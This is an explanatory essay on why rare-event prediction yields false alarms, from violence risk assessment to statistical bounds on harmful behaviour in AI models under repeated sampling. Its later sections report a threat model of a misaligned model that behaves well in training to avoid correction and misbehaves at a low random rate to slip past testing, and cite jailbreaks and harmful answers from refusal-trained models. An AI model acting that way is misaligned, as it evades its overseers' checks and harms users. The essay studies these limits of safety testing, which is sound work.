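# Whether repeated sampling of AI systems escapes the base-rate limits of human violence prediction

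## Why do predictions of rare violence produce so many false alarms?

Violence risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to harm others. Psychiatrists, courts and parole boards rely on it when they decide whom to detain and whom to release. Serious violence is rare, so when assessors search a large group for a few dangerous people, most of those they pick out turn out to be harmless, even if the method is good. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related task, since they need to know whether a system will ever do something seriously harmful. They can run the same system millions of times under conditions they choose, which nobody can do with a person. How much this helps depends on why predictions of human violence produce so many false alarms.

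The base rate is how common an event or trait is in the group being assessed. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it clears. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are dangerous. In studies of violence tools, a true positive is someone judged to be at high risk who went on to commit a violent act, and a false positive is someone judged to be at high risk who did not (Singh, 2013).

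Sensitivity, the share of dangerous people whom a test flags, is easy to confuse with positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are dangerous. A court or hospital assessing a flagged person needs the positive predictive value.

### A test that is right 95 times in 100

An early worked example comes from the law of civil commitment, the confinement of people for mental illness without a criminal conviction. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) assumed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that an exceptionally accurate test correctly classifies 95% of future killers (its sensitivity) and 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

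Suppose 100,000 people take the test, 100 of whom are future killers. The test flags 95 of the killers, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless people, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 people flagged are dangerous, so the positive predictive value is about 1.9%. Confining everyone flagged would mean confining about 53 harmless people for each killer (54 in the article), which Livermore and colleagues thought impossible to justify.

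The test wrongly flags only one harmless person in twenty. But there are 999 harmless people for every killer, so even if the test caught every killer, it would flag about 50 harmless people for each one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one line. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of one in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then:

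*odds that a flagged person is dangerous = odds before the test × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]*

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a dangerous person is to be flagged than a harmless one. For the 1968 test it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 999 by 19 gives odds of 19 to 999, and 19 out of 1,018 is again 1.9%. This form separates the test's performance, measured by the likelihood ratio, from the share of dangerous people in the group, which sets the starting odds.

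Livermore and colleagues then considered a higher-risk group, supposing for the sake of argument that people with paranoia kill at five times the ordinary rate, although they knew of no actuarial data to support this. Confining everyone in the group would detain 199 people who would never kill for each one who would. Applying the 95% test within the group would reduce that to about ten harmless people for each dangerous one, because multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 995 by 19 gives 95 to 995.

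The same test can also look excellent. *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (Mossman, 2000), a forensic psychiatrist's commentary, describes a hypothetical tool with the same 95% sensitivity and specificity, applied to psychiatric inpatients, a quarter of whom will commit a seriously violent act. The table below shows the results the test would give for 100,000 people from each of the three groups.

| Group | Base rate | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Positive predictive value |
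|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Group at five times the risk | 0.5% | 475 | 4,975 | 8.7% |
| Psychiatric inpatients | 25% | 23,750 | 3,750 | 86% |

The number of harmless people flagged is nearly the same in the general population and in the group at five times the risk. The positive predictive value is higher in the second group because more of its members are dangerous.

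Specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity when predicting rare acts. If the 1968 test caught every killer, its positive predictive value would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. If it kept its sensitivity but wrongly flagged one harmless person in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the value would rise to about 49%. As a rule of thumb, a flag is more likely wrong than right unless the test's error rate among harmless people is no higher than the base rate.

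Singh warns that, contrary to popular belief, the base rate also influences a test's sensitivity and specificity. One plausible reason is that some violent people are more dangerous than others, and a group with many violent members may also contain more extreme cases, which are easier to spot. Bayes' rule still holds, but only with the sensitivity and specificity that apply to the group being assessed, and a tool's figures from a secure hospital may not apply in an outpatient clinic.

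### The older argument about base rates

The general point predates the 1968 article, which cites two earlier papers. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied the argument to psychological tests in general. They held that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They also complained that publications on tests almost never reported base rates, so readers could seldom tell whether a test met this standard.

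Meehl and Rosen's standard is very hard to meet when events are rare. In the 1968 example, a clinician who declared everybody harmless would be right 99.9% of the time, while the test is right 95% of the time. But that clinician would never find a killer. Counting correct decisions gives a missed killer and a wrongly confined patient the same weight, which few people would accept. The standard is therefore more useful as a warning about the word "accurate" than as a rule for choosing between tests. Meehl and Rosen had observed that their colleagues tended to equate a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*.

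Later research on suicide has supported Rosen's argument. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a prospective study that Alex Pokorny published in 1983, in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. According to the paper, later prospective studies have reported similar results.

### What violence tools achieve in practice

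Tools for predicting violence show the same pattern. Singh, Grann and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, used Swedish national registers to follow 13,806 people who had left hospital with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They used half of this group to develop a checklist of five items: male sex, a previous criminal conviction, young age, alcohol abuse and drug abuse. Of the 6,645 patients in that half with a full year of follow-up, 47 were convicted of a violent crime. The checklist flagged 41 of them, along with 4,245 patients who had no such conviction, giving a positive predictive value of 0.01.

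Singh and colleagues built the checklist to identify patients at very low risk, who could then skip a longer assessment, and they deliberately set a low threshold for a flag. It worked well for this purpose, since 2,353 of the 2,359 patients it cleared had no violent conviction within the year. A stricter threshold would not have improved prediction much, however. Only 221 patients had all five risk factors, and three of them (1.4%) went on to a violent conviction.

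The rarity of violence and the weakness of the checklist both contribute to this result. At the chosen threshold, the checklist flagged 87% of the violent patients and 64% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. But even if these patients had been given the 95% test from the 1968 example, which has a likelihood ratio of 19, only about 12% of those flagged would have been violent.

Positive predictive value is higher where the outcome is more common. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) cites a review by Fazel and colleagues of 73 samples with 24,827 people, in which the average positive predictive value was 0.41. The review covered antisocial behaviour as well as violence. The same paper reports a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.63 for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a widely studied scoring tool, which gives a likelihood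 ratio of about 2. At a base rate of 10%, fewer than one in five of the people the tool flags would be violent. Its positive predictive value would reach 0.41 only in a group where about a quarter of the members turn violent.

Machine learning has improved some tools, but predictions of rare violence still produce many false alarms. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined medical records with weekly nurses' ratings for 346 inpatients with schizophrenia in the Chinese province of Liaoning. Its algorithm had a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.84. Violence was common in this sample. In all, 123 patients had at least one incident, under a definition that included threatening gestures and damage to property. At that base rate, the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity imply a positive predictive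 value of about 72%. In a group where 1% of people become violent, the same accuracy would give a value of less than 5%.

Predictions of suicide produce an even larger share of false alarms, because suicide is rarer. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports likelihood ratios of 6 to 10. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, such algorithms would have a positive predictive value of 0.06% to 0.10%. Among patients who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, where the base rate is 2%, the value would be 11% to 17%. Even a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 50 would be wrong about almost half of the patients it flagged in that group.

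Shorter forecasts also produce a larger share of false positives, because the act has less time to happen and the base rate falls. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 paper, calculates that predictions for patients recently discharged from psychiatric care would give about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over one year, and 4,600 or more over a single day. The observed Swedish data move in the same direction. The checklist's positive predictive value rose from 0.01 at one year to 0.06 at five years, by which time more patients had had a violent conviction. A base rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified act and period.

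### A rare event or a poor test?

Mossman argues that such numbers don't show that violence prediction is bad, using the example of an airport metal detector. Suppose that its alarm sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones, and that one passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon. Of a million passengers, 1,000 are armed, and the detector catches 999 of them. It also sounds for 99,900 unarmed passengers, so about 99% of its alarms are false. Few people would call this a bad detector. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because hardly anyone brings a weapon to an airport. Most passengers also regard a false alarm as a minor inconvenience, whereas detention in a hospital is far more serious.

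In 1981 John Monahan concluded from the best research then available that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence by institutionalized patients over several years. Justice Blackmun relied on this finding in a US Supreme Court dissent two years later. Mossman reexamined one of the studies behind it, by Kozol and colleagues. Of the 49 people clinicians had judged to be violent, 35% acted violently within five years, compared with 8% of the 386 people they had judged not to be violent. Only 11% of the whole group became violent, so the people the clinicians flagged had about three times the average risk. The clinicians had real predictive skill, even though they were wrong about most of the people they flagged.

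Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure a tool's skill separately from the base rate. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen violent person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-violent person. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite a meta-analysis in which most violence tools scored between 0.7 and 0.8, well above chance.

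Mossman acknowledges that a tool can rank people well without its flags being useful. In another hypothetical case, a tool with an AUC of 0.83, above the average for such instruments, assesses 320 inpatients, a quarter of whom will be seriously violent. It flags 120 patients, of whom 60 become violent. The 200 patients it clears still have a risk of about 10%, which most clinicians would not feel able to ignore. Mossman concludes that the available methods often cannot sort patients into groups that clinicians would treat differently. The metal detector example shows that a low positive predictive value does not prove that a test is poor, but it does not justify acting on a flag that is usually wrong.

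### From people to AI models

For AI, the counterpart of the person being assessed is the model. A model is one trained AI system, identified by its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the system responds. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. An episode is one complete run of a model on one input or task. Developers can start many instances of a model and record as many episodes as they can afford.

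An assessor cannot sample the same patient repeatedly. Of the 120 inpatients whom the tool flagged in Mossman's last example, 60 did not become violent and so count as false positives. Some may never have posed any danger, while others may have had a real chance of violence that did not come about. Following up each patient once cannot distinguish the two groups, and this would be true even if violence were common. The 1968 arithmetic, however, depends only on how few dangerous people there are, so it would hold even if assessors knew for certain who had been dangerous. Judging what repeated sampling can do for AI therefore requires separating the limits on predicting human violence that come from its rarity from those that come from having a single trial per person.

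## What can repeated sampling measure in a model that cannot be measured in a person?

A parole board may read that a prisoner has a 10% risk of committing a violent act within a year of release. That year will happen once, with or without a violent act, so nobody can measure the 10% by observing it. The figure comes from a study of people who resembled the prisoner in certain ways, about one in ten of whom became violent. Philosophers call the difficulty of interpreting the probability of a one-off event the problem of the single case.

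A 10% risk of violence could describe a group of 100 people who each have a one-in-ten chance of becoming violent, or a group in which ten people are certain to become violent and the other 90 never would. A one-year follow-up would find about ten violent people in either group. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and a follow-up study estimates only this average. They treat each person's outcome as the result of one of many possible "life scenarios", in which provocations vary in strength and the person's resistance to violence varies from day to day. Someone who reoffended in one scenario might not have done so in another where no weapon was within reach, but a follow-up study records only one scenario per person.

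### Do group figures apply to individuals?

In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that the results of group-based risk scores are "virtually meaningless" for individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. Its data covered 618 violent offenders, of whom 192 committed another violent act. For the largest category, as Imrey and Dawid recount, Hart and his co-authors put the group's rate of violence between 27% and 44%, but the risk of any one member between 3% and 91%.

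The second range came from entering a sample size of one into a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. They illustrated the method with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the formula puts the player's winning rate between 74% and 76%. For one deal, it gives 12% to 99%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, objects that the winning rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, and that such an interval does not usefully describe this outcome. The chance of winning is still 75% because three quarters of the cards are not diamonds, and entering a sample size of one ignores that information.

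Mossman (2015) argues in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that the purpose of risk assessment is to guide decisions under uncertainty, not to foretell outcomes. In the paper's example, two sisters bet on pennies drawn from nine jars, with numbers that match the data on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister estimates that 17% of its pennies come from the Denver mint. She would therefore pay up to 17 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next penny is from Denver, even though she cannot say which mint it will come from. Similarly, a man of 50 who learns that half the people with his diagnosis die within five years can use that figure when deciding whether to buy an annuity that starts paying at 65.

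Paul Meehl, who co-wrote the 1968 article on civil commitment, had defended this use of group figures since 1954. He later described a patient who asks how often an operation kills people, and whose doctor replies that statistics are irrelevant because the patient is unique, an answer that would satisfy few patients. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, concludes that nobody has significantly improved on his defence. Livermore and colleagues also warned readers not to assume that understanding someone's psychology closely gives better forecasts than statistics. Of the roughly sixty studies they knew of, only one clearly favoured clinical judgment.

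Meehl and Mossman have the stronger argument. A board deciding about a prisoner has to rely on some estimate, and that estimate is less informed if the board ignores the group's record. But a group figure can be the best available guide to the decision and still not measure the prisoner's own chance of violence.

The main obstacle to treating a group's rate as one person's probability is what statisticians call the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and their rates differ. In the Swedish follow-up of people with schizophrenia, 0.7% of all patients had a violent conviction within a year, compared with 1.0% of those the checklist flagged and 1.4% of those with all five risk factors. A patient with all five belongs to all three groups. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't always solve the problem, because a person can belong to two groups that only partly overlap. *Reconciling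 Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) uses this case to state the problem formally. Adding more characteristics doesn't solve it either. As Dawid points out, the group of people who match on every detail shrinks until it holds only the person in question, whose outcome for the year hasn't happened yet.

Dawid uses Angelina Jolie's 2013 account of her preventive surgery as an example of a group figure that became a personal one. Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number appears to come from a genetic testing company's website, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes had a risk of "up to 87%" by the age of 70.

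Dawid suggests treating a forecaster's 10% risk for a prisoner as the forecaster's own betting odds, given everything the forecaster knows about this prisoner and others. Other people can check such odds over many forecasts. About 10% of the people given a 10% risk should turn out to be violent, and the match should also hold within subgroups that the forecaster could have identified in advance. A forecaster who passes such tests deserves some trust about the next case. But nobody can check the forecast for one prisoner against that prisoner's true risk, and Dawid denies that such objective individual risks exist.

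### Why not test the person again?

If one test flags too many harmless people, an obvious remedy is to repeat it. In the 1968 example, one person in 1,000 is a killer and the test is 95% accurate. If the results are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by 19, so the odds are 361 to 999 after two positive results and 6,859 to 999 after three. The table shows what happens to 100,000 people if assessors retest only those flagged the time before.

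| Positive results in a row | Killers still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are killers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Two | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Three | 86 | 12 | 87% |

Three rounds would turn a hopeless test into a fairly good one, though it would miss 14 of the 100 killers. Enough independent evidence can overcome any base rate above zero, so a low base rate alone doesn't make rare acts unpredictable.

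Independence here means that a harmless person flagged once is no more likely than any other harmless person to be flagged again. Repeat assessments of people are not independent in this sense. An assessor who fills in the Swedish checklist again next week will nearly always get the same answers from the same records, and a harmless young man with a conviction and a drinking problem will look just as dangerous as before. Retesting removes only errors that vary between tests, such as a misread file.

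Suppose the second round flags 99% of the killers and 80% of the harmless people who were flagged in the first. That leaves 94 killers and 3,996 harmless people, and the share who are killers rises from 1.9% to only 2.3%. A hundred more rounds would add little if the remaining errors come from facts about the person that don't change.

Repeating a violence assessment also wouldn't measure a person's own chance of violence, because the assessment examines signs that tend to go with violence, such as a criminal record or a drinking problem. Even a perfect reading of these signs would give the assessor only the rate of violence among people who show them. Measuring the person's own chance would require observing the same person in the same situation many times.

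Dawid shows why even repeated trials of one person might not reveal that person's risk. He imagines that a student, Karl, may resit a statistics exam as often as he likes. If Karl's attempts resemble tosses of the same coin, his failure rate over many attempts gives his risk of failing, and data about other students could not improve on it. But Karl may gain confidence whenever he passes and lose it whenever he fails. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is one half, but after three reds in a row it is four fifths. Over a long series of draws, the share of reds settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Karl's long-run pass rate would therefore depend heavily on his first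 few results, and it wouldn't reveal his chance of passing on the first attempt. Dawid sees a parallel in criminal careers, where committing one offence may make the next more likely.

### Running a frozen model again

Some people define the probability of a one-off event by imagining that the world could run again many times from the same starting point. Dawid finds this closer to science fiction than to science. But researchers can routinely run a trained model with fixed weights many times from the same starting point.

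A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights and the text so far determine a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A new instance given the same input therefore starts from the same state as the last one, but may write something different. It has no trace of earlier episodes unless someone puts them in the input. In terms of Dawid's urn, the tester puts each ball back and adds nothing, so the chance of drawing red is the same every time.

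Dawid thinks most people would accept a long-run frequency as the probability for a single trial when the trials repeat the same phenomenon under identical conditions. A tester can create those conditions by repeatedly running a frozen model on a fixed input, whereas a forecaster of human violence can only assume that other people are similar enough to the person being assessed.

The quantity that a tester can measure in this way is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given input produces the behaviour in question when someone samples the model on it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it for harmful answers under the name "query-risk". In words, their definition is:

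*elicitation probability of input x = probability that the grader marks the model's output as harmful, when the model samples that output in response to x*

If a tester runs the same input 10,000 times and a grader (a person or a program) marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. Unlike the prisoner's 10%, this estimate uses no data from other models or other inputs.

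Repetition can also mean running the model on many inputs drawn from a collection that represents how people might use it. The share of harmful episodes then estimates the average elicitation probability across the collection. This average can hide the same difference that the 10% risk hid between the two groups of people. For example, one model might have a one in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any input, while another always gives a harmful answer to one input in 1,000 and never to the rest. Running each input once produces about the same number of harmful answers from both models. Running each input many times distinguishes them, because the second model's harmful answers all come from the same few inputs. The same test on people would require each person to live the same year repeatedly.

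According to Angell and colleagues, safety testers of language models typically collect diverse prompts, or search for prompts that break the model's safeguards, and then sample only one or a few answers to each.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how much such tests can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. One request was for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details. The researchers left out jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards.

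For each request, the researchers first took a single "greedy" answer, for which the software always picks the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers at random, or more than three million per model. A separate model, trained as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that received at least one harmful answer.

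| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful answer rose from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B and from five to about 230 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe once each request had about 1,000 answers.

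The right-hand column shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the share of its answers that were harmful. A request with only one harmful answer counts, though that would suggest an elicitation probability of about 0.01%. The other column uses greedy answers, which leave out the randomness of ordinary sampling, so some requests might have drawn a harmful answer after only a few random samples. The judge can also make mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge, and with 10,000 answers per request it has many chances to mark a harmless one as harmful, so the percentages may be too high. Still, a refusal on one try is weak evidence that a model will refuse on every try.

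The elicitation probability also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the models being tested. They estimated these probabilities by importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered, more harmful version of the model and corrects for the alteration. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. For the rewording most likely to elicit a harmful answer, which asked much the same thing, it was 19%.

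The reference class problem therefore also applies to the choice of inputs. A tester can estimate the elicitation probability of one exact wording as precisely as the budget allows, but users word their requests in many ways. Any estimate of how often the model gives harmful answers in general depends on which inputs the tester includes and how much weight each one gets, much as a prisoner's estimated risk depends on the comparison group. The tester still has an advantage over the parole board, because new inputs are easy to write and the same frozen model can respond to all of them.

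### Where the contrast between people and models weakens

People leave track records, so they are not entirely single cases. Livermore and colleagues thought one could confidently predict that a man who finds sexual release only in setting fires would commit further dangerous acts. When someone repeats a behaviour often, a forecaster can estimate its frequency from that person's past and has less need to rely on a group's rate. A record is less useful for rare acts, because someone who will kill for the first time next year has the same empty record of killing as someone who never will. The conditions behind a record also vary in ways that nobody chose, so a year without violence in prison may be a poor guide to a year outside it.

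Some products give a model a memory of earlier conversations, which brings back Karl's problem, since what happened in one episode can alter the chances in the next. A tester can save the contents of the memory, treat them as part of the input, and run the model from that state as often as needed. But a model in use may accumulate a vast number of different memories, and the elicitation probability for one need not hold for another.

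An update may give a text-only model tools that let it send the emails it drafts. Its weights are the same, but it can now take actions that were impossible during the test. New weights make it a different model, and the old samples are then much like data on a similar person. They are useful evidence, but the tester has to assume that the two models are alike in the respects that matter.

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers to single requests, on models that do not write out their reasoning before they answer. To extend the method to longer conversations, they propose using a simulated user to supply the replies. The result would be a rate for the model paired with that simulated user, and real users may respond differently.

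Where these conditions hold, sampling measures a model's rate of harmful answers, which doesn't sort models into dangerous and harmless ones. The 1968 arithmetic assumed that each person either was or was not a future killer. In the experiment with the 313 requests, all five models gave at least one harmful answer, and all five refused most of the requests when they answered greedily. Whether Olmo-3-7B is dangerous has no clear answer until someone decides what rate of harmful answers is too high.

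The number of harmful answers a model produces depends on how much people use it. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It would produce an average of one harmful answer a day. A person who sent the same model ten requests would have about one chance in 100,000 of receiving one.

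## How many clean trials does it take to rule out a rare act?

A tester can estimate the rate of harmful answers by counting them in a sample, but often none turn up. A model that completes 10,000 episodes without a harmful act may have a true rate of zero. However, a model with a true rate of one in 50,000 would also complete 10,000 clean episodes about four times in five.

Surgeons face the same problem when every patient so far has done well after a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule they credit to Hanley. If none of *n* patients has had a given complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as about 3%.

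### Where the 3 comes from

Let *p* be the chance of a harmful act in one episode, and assume that the episodes are independent. The chance that one episode is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is almost equal to e^(−*pn*). The equation then holds when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation is rough for ten trials, where it gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%, but for 30 trials it gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%.

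The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% the limit is 4.6/*n*, and at 50% it is 0.7/*n*. If one harmful act appears, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

A tester who wants to bound a rate at one in a million therefore needs about three million clean episodes.

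### A million tests and a billion uses

If a developer runs a million clean episodes before releasing a model, the upper limit on the rate of harmful acts is three in a million. The model could therefore still commit as many as 3,000 harmful acts in a billion episodes after release.

The chance of at least one event in *n* episodes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for a test of a million episodes and a deployment of a billion.

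| True rate per episode | Chance that the test shows at least one act | Average number of acts in use | Chance of at least one act in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

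Larger samples expose rarer acts. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss an act with a rate of one in 100,000 about 99% of the time, and a test of a million would almost never miss it. But an act 1,000 times rarer is just as likely to happen at least once in a billion uses. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of attempts during an evaluation and then works after perhaps a million attempts in real use. The post describes evaluations as having thousands of examples, while a deployed model may receive up to billions of queries a day.

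What a test can show therefore depends on its size relative to the deployment. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment will produce fewer than one harmful act on average, the tester needs three clean test episodes for every episode of use. Showing at the same confidence that the chance of even one act is below 1% takes about 300 clean test episodes per episode of use. Few developers would spend more on testing a model than on running it for users, let alone 300 times as much.

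A model with a bad goal could benefit from this gap even if it couldn't recognise a test. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training only to avoid correction. The paper argues that even if such a model can't tell training from use, it may do best by misbehaving at random with some fixed probability. In the paper's small worked example, the best probability for the model is about 0.61, which any test would catch. A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the argument to a low rate. A model usually spends more time in use than in training, so a constant chance of catastrophic behaviour can be too small to show up in training but large enough to make such behaviour likely eventually.

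A model that misbehaves in seven episodes out of every billion has a 99.3% chance of a clean run of a million episodes, and a 99.9% chance of misbehaving at least once in the next billion. The 2019 paper calls its analysis speculative, and it is unclear whether any model could deliberately misbehave at so exact a rate. But an accidental flaw with the same constant rate would be just as likely to pass the test, so the arithmetic applies whether or not the misbehaviour is deliberate.

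### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers worked through this argument decades ago for software that people's lives depend on. The standard in civil aviation was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is hard to avoid when aircraft fly so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

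In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a claim by running the system. They took a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

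Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around this. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. Extending the trend, they estimated that reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and the rest take longer to find because they cause failures less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

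A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that the tester can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. The same applies to a developer who retrains a model after finding a harmful act in testing, because the old model's clean episodes don't count directly towards the new model's bound.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Its benchmark is the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. By 2016, Google's test cars had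 driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the same rule, that record could not exclude a death rate 200 times the human one.

The 275-million-mile figure applies only if there are no deaths. Once deaths occur, the tester has to estimate a rate instead of bounding it, which takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to show that cars are 20% safer than people. More common events can be tested in fewer miles. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take 100 cars two months.

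The RAND calculation holds only if the cars and the way people use them stay the same throughout. Strigini made this point on a mailing list for safety engineers, but he agreed with the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. Jones (2025) quotes the exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

AI testers are far better off than either group, because an episode may take seconds and many instances can run at once. Software testers have also gained from faster testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on, a short 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They mention a British reactor design whose protection system must fail no more than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion clean tests, which 1,000 computers could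 finish in three and a half days if each test took a tenth of a second. But confidence in the result is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are trustworthy.

Engineers have also avoided the problem by limiting how much they rely on software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that rate with 30,000 clean trials, and plants that need a lower failure rate must add separate safety mechanisms.

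### When a million episodes count for fewer

The bound is derived by multiplying the chances of separate episodes together, so the episodes must be independent draws from the use the tester cares about. Test sets often don't meet this requirement. A million episodes may come from 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 answers sampled for each. If a dangerous prompt produces harm every time, sampling more than one answer per prompt adds nothing. The tester then has only 1,000 trials, and up to three prompts in 1,000 could be dangerous.

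Most cases lie between the extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be about as informative as the correlated ones:

*effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]*

Here *m* is the number of episodes per prompt, and *r* is the correlation between episodes that share a prompt, which is 0 if sharing a prompt makes no difference and 1 if all episodes from a prompt turn out alike. With a million episodes, 1,000 per prompt, and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 91,000, and the upper limit rises from three in a million to about 33 in a million. The formula is only a rough guide for events this rare. The tester also has to assume a value for *r*, because it can't be estimated from a clean run, where every outcome is the same.

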